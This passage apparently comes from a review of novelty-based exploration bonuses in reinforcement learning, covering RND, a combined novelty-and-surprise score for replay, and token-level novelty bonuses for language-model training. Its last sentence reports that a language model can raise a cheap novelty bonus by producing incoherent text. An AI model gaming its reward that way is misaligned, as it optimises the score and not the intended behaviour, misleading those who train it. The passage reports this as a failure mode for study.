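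Nobody seems to have repeated the two-room comparison independently, and later work still uses the rival scores. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) uses RND to encourage exploration in groups of agents that learn together. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) scores novelty as one minus the structural similarity between a frame and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. It adds a separate surprise score and uses the sum both as an exploration bonus and to prioritize past experiences for replay.

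Researchers have also adapted novelty bonuses to the training of language models, where it is less clear what should count as new. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists the method CDE as a counterpart of RND that measures novelty token by token. It warns that some bonuses that take little compute reward unusual wording as if it were real exploration, so a model can raise its novelty score by producing incoherent text.
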